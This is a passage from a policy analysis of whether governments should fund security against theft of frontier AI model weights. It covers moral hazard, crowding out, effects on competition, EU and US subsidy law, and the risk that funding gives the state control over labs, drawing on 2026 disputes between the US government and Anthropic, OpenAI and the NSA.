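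Public money can also push up prices. Austan Goolsbee found that federal research funding raises the pay of scientists and engineers, which makes private research more expensive. Security engineers who understand both AI clusters and foreign intelligence services are scarce, and training more takes years. In the meantime, a large subsidy might mainly raise their salaries, or move them from one lab to another or out of the government agencies that are supposed to help.

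### What insurance does to the incentive to take care

When the state covers part of a loss instead of part of a purchase, the danger is moral hazard. Suppose the government promised Company B half of whatever a theft cost it. B's own loss would fall from $8 billion to $4 billion. Its gain from the upgrade would fall from $1.2 billion to $0.6 billion, which is less than the upgrade's price, so B would no longer buy it. Any promise to cover more than a sixth of the loss would have the same effect.

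*Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) works out this logic for buildings that terrorists might attack. A well-protected target normally pays a lower insurance premium. If it has coverage of I and reduces its chance of a loss by d, a fair premium falls by d × I. If the state pays a share s of the premium, the target saves only (1 – s) × d × I. For a building with $1 billion of coverage, cutting the risk from 2 to 1 percent saves the owner $10 million a year without the subsidy, but only $4 million if the state pays 60 percent of the premium. The subsidized owner would then turn down guards who cost $5 million a year.

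Lakdawalla and Zanjani consider it a benefit that subsidized insurance leads owners to buy less protection. In their model, terrorists move on to easier targets, like the burglar in Kunreuther and Heal's example, so owners would otherwise buy too much. At an AI lab, buying less protection would usually do harm, because a theft hurts the wider public and labs probably already buy too little protection against states. The argument for less protection would apply only if better security at one lab mainly sent spies to another. The paper is also purely theoretical, with no data on how much less protection insured owners bought.

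Their analysis of public protection is easier to apply to labs. Targets may buy more private protection if government protection makes it work better, but they cut back if government protection does the same job. Warnings about a foreign hacking group make a lab's own monitoring more useful, so threat intelligence probably encourages private effort. A government vault for model weights replaces the lab's vault and probably discourages private effort. The crowding-out studies deal with money, so they do not capture this point in favor of services.

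The United States has subsidized terrorism insurance since 2002, and the program's original terms show one way to limit moral hazard. It offered up to $100 billion of coverage against attacks by foreign interests, with the government and insurers sharing the losses, according to the Cato Institute (2005), a libertarian think tank. Before the government contributed, each insurer had to pay a deductible of 7 percent of its premiums in the first year, rising to 15 percent in the third, according to an earlier Cato Institute article.

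The deductible gave insurers a reason to care about the risks they took on, but it gave landlords a reason to improve security only if insurers charged less for well-guarded buildings. Insurers know much less about AI labs than about office towers, so they would struggle to set such prices. They would also find it harder to know when to pay. An explosion is obvious, but a lab may never discover that a spy has copied its model, because the original stays in place.

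Congress designed the program to last three years but has renewed it repeatedly. Temporary help for AI labs could last just as long if companies built their plans around it.

### Ways a lab might take less care

A lab might wait for a facility that the government has promised. If the $1 billion upgrade lasts six years and its benefits are spread evenly, Company B comes out $0.2 billion ahead by buying now. But if it expects a free government facility in two years, it does better to wait, because it gives up $0.4 billion of protection and saves $1 billion. During the two-year wait, outsiders bear an extra expected loss of $1.35 billion, plus about $0.7 billion for every year the facility is late. Secure facilities take a long time to build, so a government that announces one before funding it could make labs less secure for years.

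Free security might also lead a lab to train a more dangerous model. For example, a model might earn a company $0.7 billion but need $1 billion of security. The company would drop the project if it had to pay for the security, but would go ahead if the state paid. Outsiders would still face a 5 percent chance of a $27 billion loss, or $1.35 billion on average. The public would have spent $1 billion to take on that risk, while the company gained $0.7 billion and users gained whatever benefit the model gave them.

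This worry assumes that security costs now hold labs back, which is mostly untrue. Labs train frontier models at around SL3 without waiting for SL5, so better protection would often make work they were going to do anyway safer. The exception is Anthropic, which delayed its next model partly because of the security of its weights. If a government had already secured them, it would have removed one of the few constraints on the company's pace.

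If government hackers had tested a lab's network or officials had approved its building, the lab could blame the state after a breach. It could tell customers, courts and Congress that it had done what the experts asked. Officials who had vouched for the lab would have their own reasons to play down the failure. The lab would then lose less from a breach and have less reason to look for weaknesses the government had missed. Test attacks carry less of this risk if the government reports what it found without certifying that the lab is safe.

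### The dispute over a backstop for OpenAI

The closest public debate about moral hazard and AI companies was about funding for data centers, not security. In early November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal "backstop" for the company's investments in them. Many people took this to mean that taxpayers would cover the losses if the investments failed. Friar later said the word had "muddied the point."

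OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on November 6 that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He posted this hours after David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, had ruled out a federal bailout for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that other officials said the idea was not under consideration.

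Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter of November 18 (Senate Banking Committee, 2025) that OpenAI had asked the government in writing to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, and to use the Defense Production Act for grants or loan guarantees. She wrote that the company had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, and suspected it of tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the state would have to rescue it. She objected to taxpayers carrying the risk while executives and investors kept the profits, not to tax credits and guarantees in general.

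Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, replied that a large bank's failure can bring down other banks, whereas Silicon Valley is used to companies failing. This is a fair point about ordinary technology firms, but it could be weaker for a lab whose security the government funds. Once a government has built a lab an SL5 site because its models matter to national defense, officials could hardly let the company go bankrupt, dismiss its guards and sell its weights to the highest bidder. Lenders would know this and might charge the lab less for risky loans. Israel's advance payment for El Al's security tickets shows that a government can also use a security budget to rescue a company.

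Denials made in good times may not hold in a crisis, so some opponents want a commitment beforehand. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailout requests. A year after the original dispute, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asked Democrats to reject public money for the industry's financial troubles under any circumstances. Such a rule might prevent a bailout, but if badly written, it could also block payment for a secure facility that a defense agency needs.

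### What would keep a lab careful

Supporters of public funding can reply that a breach still hurts the lab. Company B loses $8 billion if someone steals its model, no matter who paid for its security. A grant for equipment doesn't reduce that loss, so it creates less moral hazard than insurance or a limit on liability. This reply is weakest for the thefts that matter most to governments, because a lab may lose almost nothing from a theft it never discovers or can keep secret.

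Contract terms can also keep the company exposed. With matching payments, the government adds a fixed amount to each dollar the lab spends, so the lab shares the cost of any waste. With a deductible, the lab bears the first part of a loss. The deductible would have to be high for Company B to keep buying the upgrade. With a $7 billion deductible, the upgrade would still be worth $1.05 billion to B. With a $5 billion deductible, it would be worth $0.75 billion, and B would stop buying it.

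The government can also pay only after its own hackers have tested the defenses and failed to get in. That would deal with the kind of misuse that Boeing and Peters found, because a lab that had spent the money elsewhere would probably fail the test. It would also give labs a reason to fix weaknesses that no real attacker had yet exposed.

None of these terms stops public money from replacing private spending. Company B would match the government's money, pass the test and collect its $0.55 billion for an upgrade it was going to buy anyway. To avoid that, the government has to pay only for measures that even a lab with $8 billion at stake would not buy on its own.

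## Would public funding favor the largest AI companies?

A security subsidy gives a lab a financial advantage over competitors that get nothing, so public funding could strengthen the companies that already lead. It could also help smaller companies catch up, because they find the same protection much harder to afford. The effect depends on which companies are eligible and what the funding covers.

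### How support could entrench the leaders

Zelikow and colleagues wrote in 2024 that only a handful of companies could do the most advanced AI work. They suspected that the high cost of computing power, energy and safety work made the industry a "natural oligopoly." Foreign intelligence services have less reason to steal from other companies, so a program to protect the model weights most worth stealing would support these few even if the law named none of them. A size threshold could have the same effect. Illinois's $500 million revenue threshold for audits spares smaller companies a burden, but a subsidy with the same threshold would exclude them from funding.

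Secure status may be worth more to a lab than the funding itself. Under the federal purchasing model that Mitch and colleagues describe, only labs at SL4 or SL5 could handle the government's more sensitive data. If public money paid for a lab's secure site, that lab could bid for work that its rivals could not. Banks and hospitals might also prefer a supplier that had passed a government review.

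Meeting security standards could also help a lab get electricity sooner. In *Compute in America*, Datta proposes zones where the government speeds up energy permits for companies that meet AI security standards. He gives the example of a power line that took a decade to get approval. A lab that gets power years before a competitor might gain far more than it spent on guards and shielded rooms. A newcomer could get the same benefit only if it could afford to meet the standards.

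The leading labs also help write the standard through the SL5 Task Force, which needs their engineers because few outsiders know how a frontier lab works. But these engineers may choose requirements that fit their own company's buildings and software, and a newcomer would then have to pay to adapt its own.

A dispute in 2026 shows how smaller companies can be left out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models by August 1 and previewed it only with selected technology companies. According to Semafor, officials generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from the talks. In September, 28 groups from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to publish the framework. They warned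 that sharing it with only the largest companies could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs."

The framework is about testing models, not paying for security, but security guidance could cause the same problem. If the NSA classifies the guidance that Congress ordered in 2025, a small company without staff who hold security clearances could not read it.

The size of the advantage depends on what the government buys. For a company with $30 billion in yearly revenue, a $300 million secure inference facility would cost 1 percent of revenue, so getting it free would hardly change the company's position. A $20 billion full-scale site would cost two-thirds of revenue, and much of the money could go to chips and power that help the company build better models. A program that pays only the extra cost of security is a much smaller threat to competition than one that pays for the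 whole site.

### Why a rule without money can hurt small firms more

Much of the cost of security is fixed. A shielded building or a formally verified program costs about as much for a small company as for a large one. A company with $300 million in yearly revenue would have to spend all of it on a $300 million facility, a price within RAND's range for an enterprise-scale version. Even the proof-of-concept version, at $37–50 million, would take 12 to 17 percent of that revenue.

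The table compares four ways to pay for the $300 million facility. The figures are one-time costs as a share of one year's revenue.

| Arrangement | Company with $30 billion in revenue | Company with $300 million in revenue | Public cost for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each must build one, without funding | 1 percent | 100 percent | Nothing |
| Each gets a 30 percent tax credit | 0.7 percent | 70 percent | $180 million |
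| Each pays up to 1 percent of revenue, the state pays the rest | 1 percent | 1 percent | $297 million |
| They share one facility and pay for the space they use (half and one-twentieth) | 0.5 percent | 5 percent | $135 million, or less if others rent the rest |

The tax credit gives both companies $90 million but still leaves the small one with a bill it cannot pay. A cap based on revenue makes the burden equal, but the public then pays almost the full price of a building for each small company. The shared facility helps the small company nearly as much as the cap does, at less than half the public cost.

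Mitch and colleagues warn that overly strict security standards may favor well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. They cite evidence from other industries, including defense, where burdensome security rules led some small suppliers to give up or avoid government work.

Flexible rules don't fully remove the disadvantage small companies face. If a regulator sets only the goal, a small company can choose the cheapest way to reach it, but it needs someone who can assess the risks and write a convincing plan. Small health care providers struggled with the risk assessments that federal privacy rules required, even though the health department offered templates and interactive tools. A detailed checklist is easier to follow, but it may require measures that make little sense for a small firm.

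A subsidy could lower these barriers, but promoting competition and improving security would mean funding different companies. Small firms need help most, and research on subsidies suggests that they are also less likely to use it to replace their own spending, but the largest labs hold the most valuable weights. When Congress paid to replace Huawei equipment, it could give priority to small carriers because their networks were themselves the danger. A small AI company may have nothing that a state would work hard to steal. A $300 million facility that reduced the chance of theft by 15 percentage points would be worth building only if a theft would cost society more than $2 billion.

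Exempting small developers from the strictest rules would often make more sense than paying for them to comply. Funding makes sense for a small company whose models have become dangerous or valuable before it has enough revenue to secure them.

### Developers that publish their weights

The program would do little for a company that plans to publish its model weights, because many of the most expensive SL5 measures are meant to keep weights from leaking. Such a company still has to stop attackers from tampering with a model before release, and it may want to protect its research methods and unreleased models.

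A subsidy would help closed labs much more than open-weight developers. If a closed lab has to spend 5 percent of its revenue on protecting its weights, an open-weight rival that doesn't have this expense has a cost advantage, and a subsidy would remove it. The rival could reasonably call this aid to a competitor. The closed lab could reply that open-weight developers also put the public at risk, since anyone can remove a released model's safety training, and that they don't pay for that risk either.

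In a July 2026 open letter hosted by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, open-weight developers and their supporters asked the government for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared training data and tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. They argue that closed models "can be breached" and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The letter takes no position on public money for protecting weights, though such a program could compete with the signatories' own funding requests.

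Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them, and cloud companies rent out the computing power. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open models.

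OpenAI and Google later signed the letter, but Anthropic was not on the August list. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) calls Anthropic the industry's clearest public skeptic of open-weight frontier models. Amodei argues that a developer cannot recall or update weights after releasing them. But the industry is not neatly split between open and closed companies. Of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, all except Oracle also signed the letter.

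Open-weight developers have more to fear from a program that pairs money for closed labs with limits on open release. Zelikow and colleagues want developers to withhold frontier weights unless independent evaluators have tested the model. They also see a good argument for pairing controls on open models with better protection of weights at other frontier companies, because adversaries could otherwise steal what they can't download. This is consistent as security policy, but open-weight developers would lose their way of doing business while closed labs got help with their bills. The paper also notes that investors may abandon whichever approach loses, so governments may soon have to judge which kind of industry serves their needs. A large security subsidy could influence which approach wins before anyone had openly made that judgment.

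### What investors and competition advocates have said

Start-up investors have mostly criticized regulation rather than subsidies. In an op-ed first published in the Wall Street Journal, the venture capital firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) argued that the true purpose of AI regulation is to suppress open-source innovation and deter start-ups. It said big companies had used "security" against smaller rivals before, citing Microsoft in the 1990s. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it profits if they face fewer rules. But its point about compliance costs is consistent with RAND's evidence, and funding open to start-ups would partly address it.

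Other critics doubt that public money would reach small firms. *The political economy of artificial intelligence*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, warns that public funds "risk flowing along the same old channels" unless governments reform procurement, transparency and competition policy. It compares AI rules to the Dodd-Frank banking law, which it says entrenched big banks because they could afford compliance departments. From the left, a press release on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, quotes a description of a federal AI directive as a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech." That complaint was about federal AI policy in general, but a security subsidy would probably attract similar criticism, especially if the lab receiving it had just reported record revenue.

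Some competition advocates want the government to build its own capacity instead. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that publicly run AI and utility-style regulation would serve national security better than unregulated national champions. It suggests separating chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers, comparing a company that combines these businesses to a railroad that owns a coal company and can overcharge competing mines. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, questions whether that threat is real in AI and says the industry has benefited greatly from public-private partnerships.

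*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, is less radical. It calls for more competition among computing providers, fairer conditions for model developers and open ways to distribute AI. Just Security reports that CSET, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the News/Media Alliance asked for measures to support "Little Tech" when the government was preparing its AI Action Plan. A security program that relied on one large cloud company would work against CSET's goal of more competition among computing providers.

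### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

The European Union restricts selective support more tightly than the United States does. Article 107 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union generally prohibits state aid. A measure counts as aid if it meets four tests:

- It comes from the state or uses state resources.
- It gives a company an advantage that the company would not get on the market.
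- It favors certain companies or products.
- It distorts or threatens competition and affects trade between member states.

A French grant to secure the data centers of Mistral, a French AI developer, would probably meet all four. Support in any form can count, including a free building or cheap power. Small amounts are exempt, but the usual limit is €300,000 per company over three years, about a thousandth of the price of the facility in the table.

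Some security help may not count as aid. The European Commission, which enforces the rules, treats tasks such as policing, including security at airports, as the state's own work. Compensation must not exceed the cost of the task, and paying for something companies normally fund themselves can still be aid. By that reasoning, warnings about foreign spies would probably be allowed, but guards and locked rooms at a lab would be harder to justify.

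A government can ask the Commission to approve aid, for instance for an important project of common European interest, but it normally has to wait for approval before paying. The aid must be necessary and proportionate, and it must change what the company does, which is much the same as the additionality test. If the government pays without approval, the company may have to repay the money with interest. Article 346 makes an exception for essential security interests connected with arms and war material, but that exception would be hard to apply to a commercial model with mostly civilian users. The state aid rules do not cover money that EU institutions manage themselves.

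Google DeepMind is headquartered in Britain, where authorities check their own subsidies against a list of principles. One is that a subsidy should not normally pay for what the company would have funded anyway. But the law exempts subsidies given to safeguard national security, so the British government could support a single lab more easily than an EU member state could.

American law has no general ban on selective subsidies. Congress can help one company by name, as it did with the Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979. The Competition in Contracting Act normally requires open competition when agencies buy something, with exceptions such as when only one supplier is capable or the agency's needs must stay secret. Grant rules encourage competition but are looser. The agreements the Pentagon signed with AI labs in 2025 call for competition only as far as practicable.

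Antitrust law applies to the labs but not to the federal government funding them. The labs could face antitrust problems if they exchanged sensitive business information or jointly adopted a standard that shut out rivals. IFP wants regulators and Congress to create an antitrust safe harbor for sharing information about threats, building on guidance from 2014. Zelikow and colleagues think the Defense Production Act already gives the president enough authority to set up a partnership with the labs. No general rule on subsidies protects competitors, so Congress would still have to write safeguards for them into the program.

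### Ways to limit the advantage

Publishing security designs is the cheapest way to keep public funding from favoring the largest companies. RAND has published its strategy for secure inference data centers, and Thiergart and colleagues have published their draft SL5 standard. Any company can use this work without paying to repeat it. But companies would still have to pay for construction, and governments won't publish details that would help an attacker. They could publish the requirements and give the sensitive details to any company with cleared staff, whatever its size.

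Drafting the standard openly would also reduce the leading labs' influence over it. The payment card industry writes its own security rules with advice from banks, merchants and payment processors. Mitch and colleagues also describe how federal agencies publish draft rules for comment and estimate the rules' costs. An agency writing an SL5 standard could estimate the costs separately for large and small developers.

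Shared facilities do more to reduce each developer's fixed costs. The government could let any developer rent space in a secure site at the same price per unit of computing power. The operator should not develop competing models, or it might favor its own. If companies donated the hardware, as IFP suggests, they might expect priority access. Rivals would also need to trust that their systems were isolated from each other, and a site with several labs' models would be an especially attractive target for attackers. In an emergency, someone would have to decide which developer's model to move in first.

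Eligibility for funding could depend on the AI model instead of the company, with training computation as the test, as in Mitch and colleagues' model of mandatory standards. The same few labs would qualify at first, but a newcomer would join them once it trained a powerful enough model. By then, though, a spy may already have copied the weights. To help newcomers in time, the program would have to accept companies based on credible training plans, and officials would have to judge which plans were credible.

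Zelikow and colleagues argue that a company that receives special government support should not be able to turn it into an unfair competitive advantage. They note that the United States used to prevent this by limiting vertical and horizontal integration. Such limits might stop a supported lab from buying a chipmaker (vertical) or another lab (horizontal). They also cite the duties of railroads and other "common carriers," which had to serve all customers. Two of the coauthors have ties to the industry: Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Cuéllar, who sits on the board of the AI company Inflection.

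Integration limits would be hardest to apply to Google, which already makes chips, runs a cloud business and develops frontier models. A strict rule would exclude it from the program or force it to split up, leaving some of the most valuable model weights without support in the meantime. A narrower rule could require supported companies to keep separate accounts for the secure site and charge the full market price for any commercial work done there. This would make it harder for a lab to use public security money to undercut its rivals, though it would not make the industry less concentrated.

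## Would public funding give the government control of the labs?

A rule that stopped a supported lab from buying a chipmaker would give the government a say in the lab's business. If the government also vetted the lab's staff and owned its buildings, it could gain much more influence. Some of this influence comes with any security program, because protecting a site requires deciding who may enter it. Control over research, model releases or the choice of customers goes beyond what security requires, since a lab can make those decisions itself and still be secure.

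### How help can become control

If only people with security clearances may work near the model weights, the government decides whom the lab can employ there. American courts rarely overrule a decision to deny or revoke a clearance, and a president can use clearances to punish a company. In April 2025 President Trump suspended the clearances of staff at the security firm SentinelOne, pending a review, because the firm employed Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election.

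Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale SL5 sites, so it would decide what happens inside them. If the law required SL5 for the most capable models and no private site met that level, officials could stop a training run by refusing it space. Ordinary security rules could also affect research. Under the draft SL5 standard, code can run next to the weights only after someone has tested and signed it. If that person works for the government, the government could block an experiment by refusing to approve its code.

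Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. If models and the methods behind them became state secrets, as Arnold proposes for the highest tier, an employee who told a journalist about a safety problem could be committing a crime. Outside evaluators would need clearances, and an evaluator who needs an agency's permission to see a model may hesitate to criticize that agency. Some evaluators have already begun to move closer to national security bodies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI.

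A lab that depends on government support also has to take threats to withdraw it seriously. The strength of such a threat depends much more on how hard the support is to replace than on how much the government spends. A lab that lost $100 million a year in funding for guards could pay for them itself. A lab that trains its models at a government site might need years to build its own, and might accept almost any demand in the meantime. This is a problem for supporters of in-kind services, because they favor services that labs cannot buy elsewhere, and those give the government the most leverage.

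| Support | Control it requires | Further control it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grant for equipment | Audits of the spending | Little after the last payment |
| Threat intelligence | Rules for handling secret reports | Pressure, if the lab relies on the warnings |
| Vetting | A say in who can reach the weights | A say in whom the lab hires |
| Test attacks | Access to the lab's network | Early knowledge of unreleased models |
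| Government-owned site | Rules on entry, code and data | A veto over what the lab trains or releases |

### Aschenbrenner's case for government protection

Some people think the state has to take a leading role despite these risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that only government help could protect labs against the most capable states. He cites an unnamed security expert who thought that China could probably steal a lab's model weights even after an all-out private effort to secure them, if it made the theft its top priority. The expert thought that getting the chance below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

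Aschenbrenner's reasons concern legal power and experience more than money. He thinks only the state can vet employees intensively enough, threaten them with prison for leaking secrets and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how other states attack. Researchers would work in rooms built for secret intelligence, under constant monitoring and with much less freedom to leave. No one could run code without other people's approval. He would protect the data centers that serve customers as strictly as those that train models, so these rules would also apply to the commercial side of the business.

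He accepts that this would slow research. But he argues that if every American lab worked 10 percent more slowly, 90 percent of the country's pace would still count as an advantage over China, whereas none of it would if spies stole everything.

This argument supports government help better than it supports government control. The estimate of China's chances is one person's judgment, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's own security record is imperfect. Several of the powers he lists don't require the state to run the labs. An employee who steals trade secrets for a foreign government already faces up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, and an agency could vet a lab's staff while the lab chose its own research. Aschenbrenner, however, predicts that the United States will eventually bring the leading labs into a national project like the Manhattan Project.

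### Soft nationalization

A project like that would be hard to organize. The AI industry has attracted more than $1 trillion in private funding and employs tens of thousands of people, and Google's lab is tightly bound up with the rest of a very large company. People who expect "soft nationalization" think Washington can get what it wants without taking ownership. It would add controls one at a time as new security worries arose, and most of them have lighter and heavier forms:

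- Oversight could start with reports and inspections and lead to officials permanently stationed at the lab, like the NRC's resident inspectors at nuclear plants.
- Government advisers could give way to board seats or a veto over the choice of chief executive.
- A duty to report large training runs could become a duty to get approval for them.
- Checks on customers' identities could become a list of approved customers, or a state agency could become the only distributor.

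Some people predict that governments will gradually gain control of the labs, though they don't necessarily want this to happen. Security funding fits that prediction because each step toward control would seem reasonable. An official who inspects a secure site has to know which models are there, and an agency that knows about an unreleased model may want a say in its release. But the prediction is hard to disprove, because almost any new rule can count as evidence of gradual control. It also leaves open how far the process will go and whether courts and elections might reverse it.

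### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government's most public clash with a lab in 2026 was about how the military could use a model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). In late February the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws. The label let it exclude Claude from its supply chain. Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

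The courts have disagreed. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but found that it had illegally retaliated against a critic. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge did not think a contractor's honest enforcement of its limits counted as that kind of risk under the law. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling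 gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The Pentagon has a legitimate interest here, because a commander cannot rely on a tool that may refuse an order. But the case shows why some people fear that state control would threaten civil liberties. A lab that objects to mass surveillance can protect the public only if it can withstand the consequences of refusing. Anthropic could, because defense contracts brought in very little of its revenue. Refusing would have been much riskier for the company if the Pentagon had owned the building that held its model weights.

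### Limits on who could use new models

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company said it received no details of the security concern behind it, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, which it said was the only way to comply.

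The concern was the model's safeguards rather than stolen weights. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's guardrails, which posed a cybersecurity risk.

On June 26 the government let a select group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and it lifted the order within a few days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Also on June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a few organizations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping the process would not become "the long-term default," though the company thought cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

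Insurance Journal (2026) notes that an executive order that same month had said the government was not creating a licensing system for AI models. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was choosing which companies got early access to the most advanced models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same story, reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a White House official denied that the White House approved companies' releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also calls participation voluntary, though CNBC's sources disagreed. A lab may find it hard to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just forced a competitor to shut off its best models.

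Some of the president's allies objected that the limits would make the country lose its lead. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, warned that the United States would abandon its strategy of favoring innovation "at our peril," according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Foreign customers may also look elsewhere. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Chinese models will be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country is close enough in data centers or chips to make Washington reconsider (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, 2026). At the G7 summit in June, there was much talk of "tech sovereignty," or relying less on American companies (Axios' *AI+ Government*).

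Public funding could add to that distrust. A European bank might accept an American supplier that obeys American law but hesitate to use one whose servers are in a building owned by the US government.

### A testing framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. That month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc." By September 3, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the allegation that officials could use it to hide corruption or the manipulation of AI models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy was among the critics.

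The allegation is about abuses that secrecy makes possible, and is not evidence that officials have committed any. Officials also have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a developer that knew the test questions could train a model to pass them. That doesn't justify hiding which models the tests cover, who makes the decisions or how a company can appeal. An official who can delay a release under unpublished rules could favor a donor or punish a critic, and the affected company might never be able to prove it.

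A security program would be much more secret than a testing framework, because its records would describe a lab's weaknesses. Congress could let a committee read the records, but the public would have to trust that committee.

### The NSA and cryptography research

Late in 2026 the dispute extended to the labs' own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption, according to VandeHei. The administration asked them to pause this work. VandeHei was not sure all three did, but two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that they had. Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026)).

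The NSA also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency, according to a New York Times report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering broader rules. Under these, people in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see significant code-breaking results before others did, and commercial users would find it harder to search for weaknesses in encryption. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

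The agency responded to the reports on December 8, saying it was "not slowing down advances in technology," according to The Straits Times. The statement contradicts the general charge but does not address the specific request to pause, so the denial and the reports could both be partly true.

Altman supported the government, telling a podcast that breaking codes was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work. VandeHei also thought the cooperation was smart and proactive. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thought it would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Geller reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) that leading companies and independent experts argued that controls on research would harm national security.

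The harm could be considerable. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. Two months would be about two-thirds of that lead, although only in one field. Some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified their results. The last American attempt to limit encryption so strictly, in the 1990s, ultimately failed. But it targeted software that people wanted to use and export, and a secret method for breaking codes might be easier to contain, at least for a while.

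### Shares in return for aid

A government can also ask for a stake in a company it funds. In August 2025 the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the chipmaker Intel for a stake of just under 10 percent. Most of the money was grants that Intel had applied for and been awarded but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a program to make secure chips for the military. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

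A similar deal with a leading lab would give the government a much smaller stake. Insurance Journal reported in June that Anthropic's valuation exceeded $900 billion. At that price, the $20 billion for a full-scale secure site would buy about 2 percent of the company, and the cost of RAND's most expensive inference facility would buy less than 0.04 percent. Shares could let taxpayers benefit from a lab's success, but clearances and government-owned buildings would give officials far more power over the lab than shares would.

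Owning shares could also weaken the government's judgment. A strict security rule that delayed a model would lower the value of the state's investment, so officials might put the company's profits ahead of protecting the public.

### Would refusing public money keep a lab independent?

In none of these disputes is there any sign that the government's power came from a security subsidy.

| Event in 2026 | What the government sought to influence | Its means |
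|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations, from February | The military's use of Claude | Procurement and supply-chain law |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Customers and foreign staff | Export controls |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June | First customers | A request |
| Testing framework, August | Tests of new models | A voluntary agreement |
| Cryptography pauses, from October | Research | A request |

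The state can already block exports, stop buying from a lab and make requests that companies are afraid to refuse, so a lab can't expect to stay independent just by refusing money. People who object that funding would lead to control have to explain how much it would add to these powers.

Public funding could add a lot to the government's control if it took away a lab's ability to resist. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and has so far won one of its two cases. It kept operating in the meantime because it had its own buildings, staff and customers. A lab on a government-owned site could also sue, but officials could make its daily work difficult long before a judge ruled.

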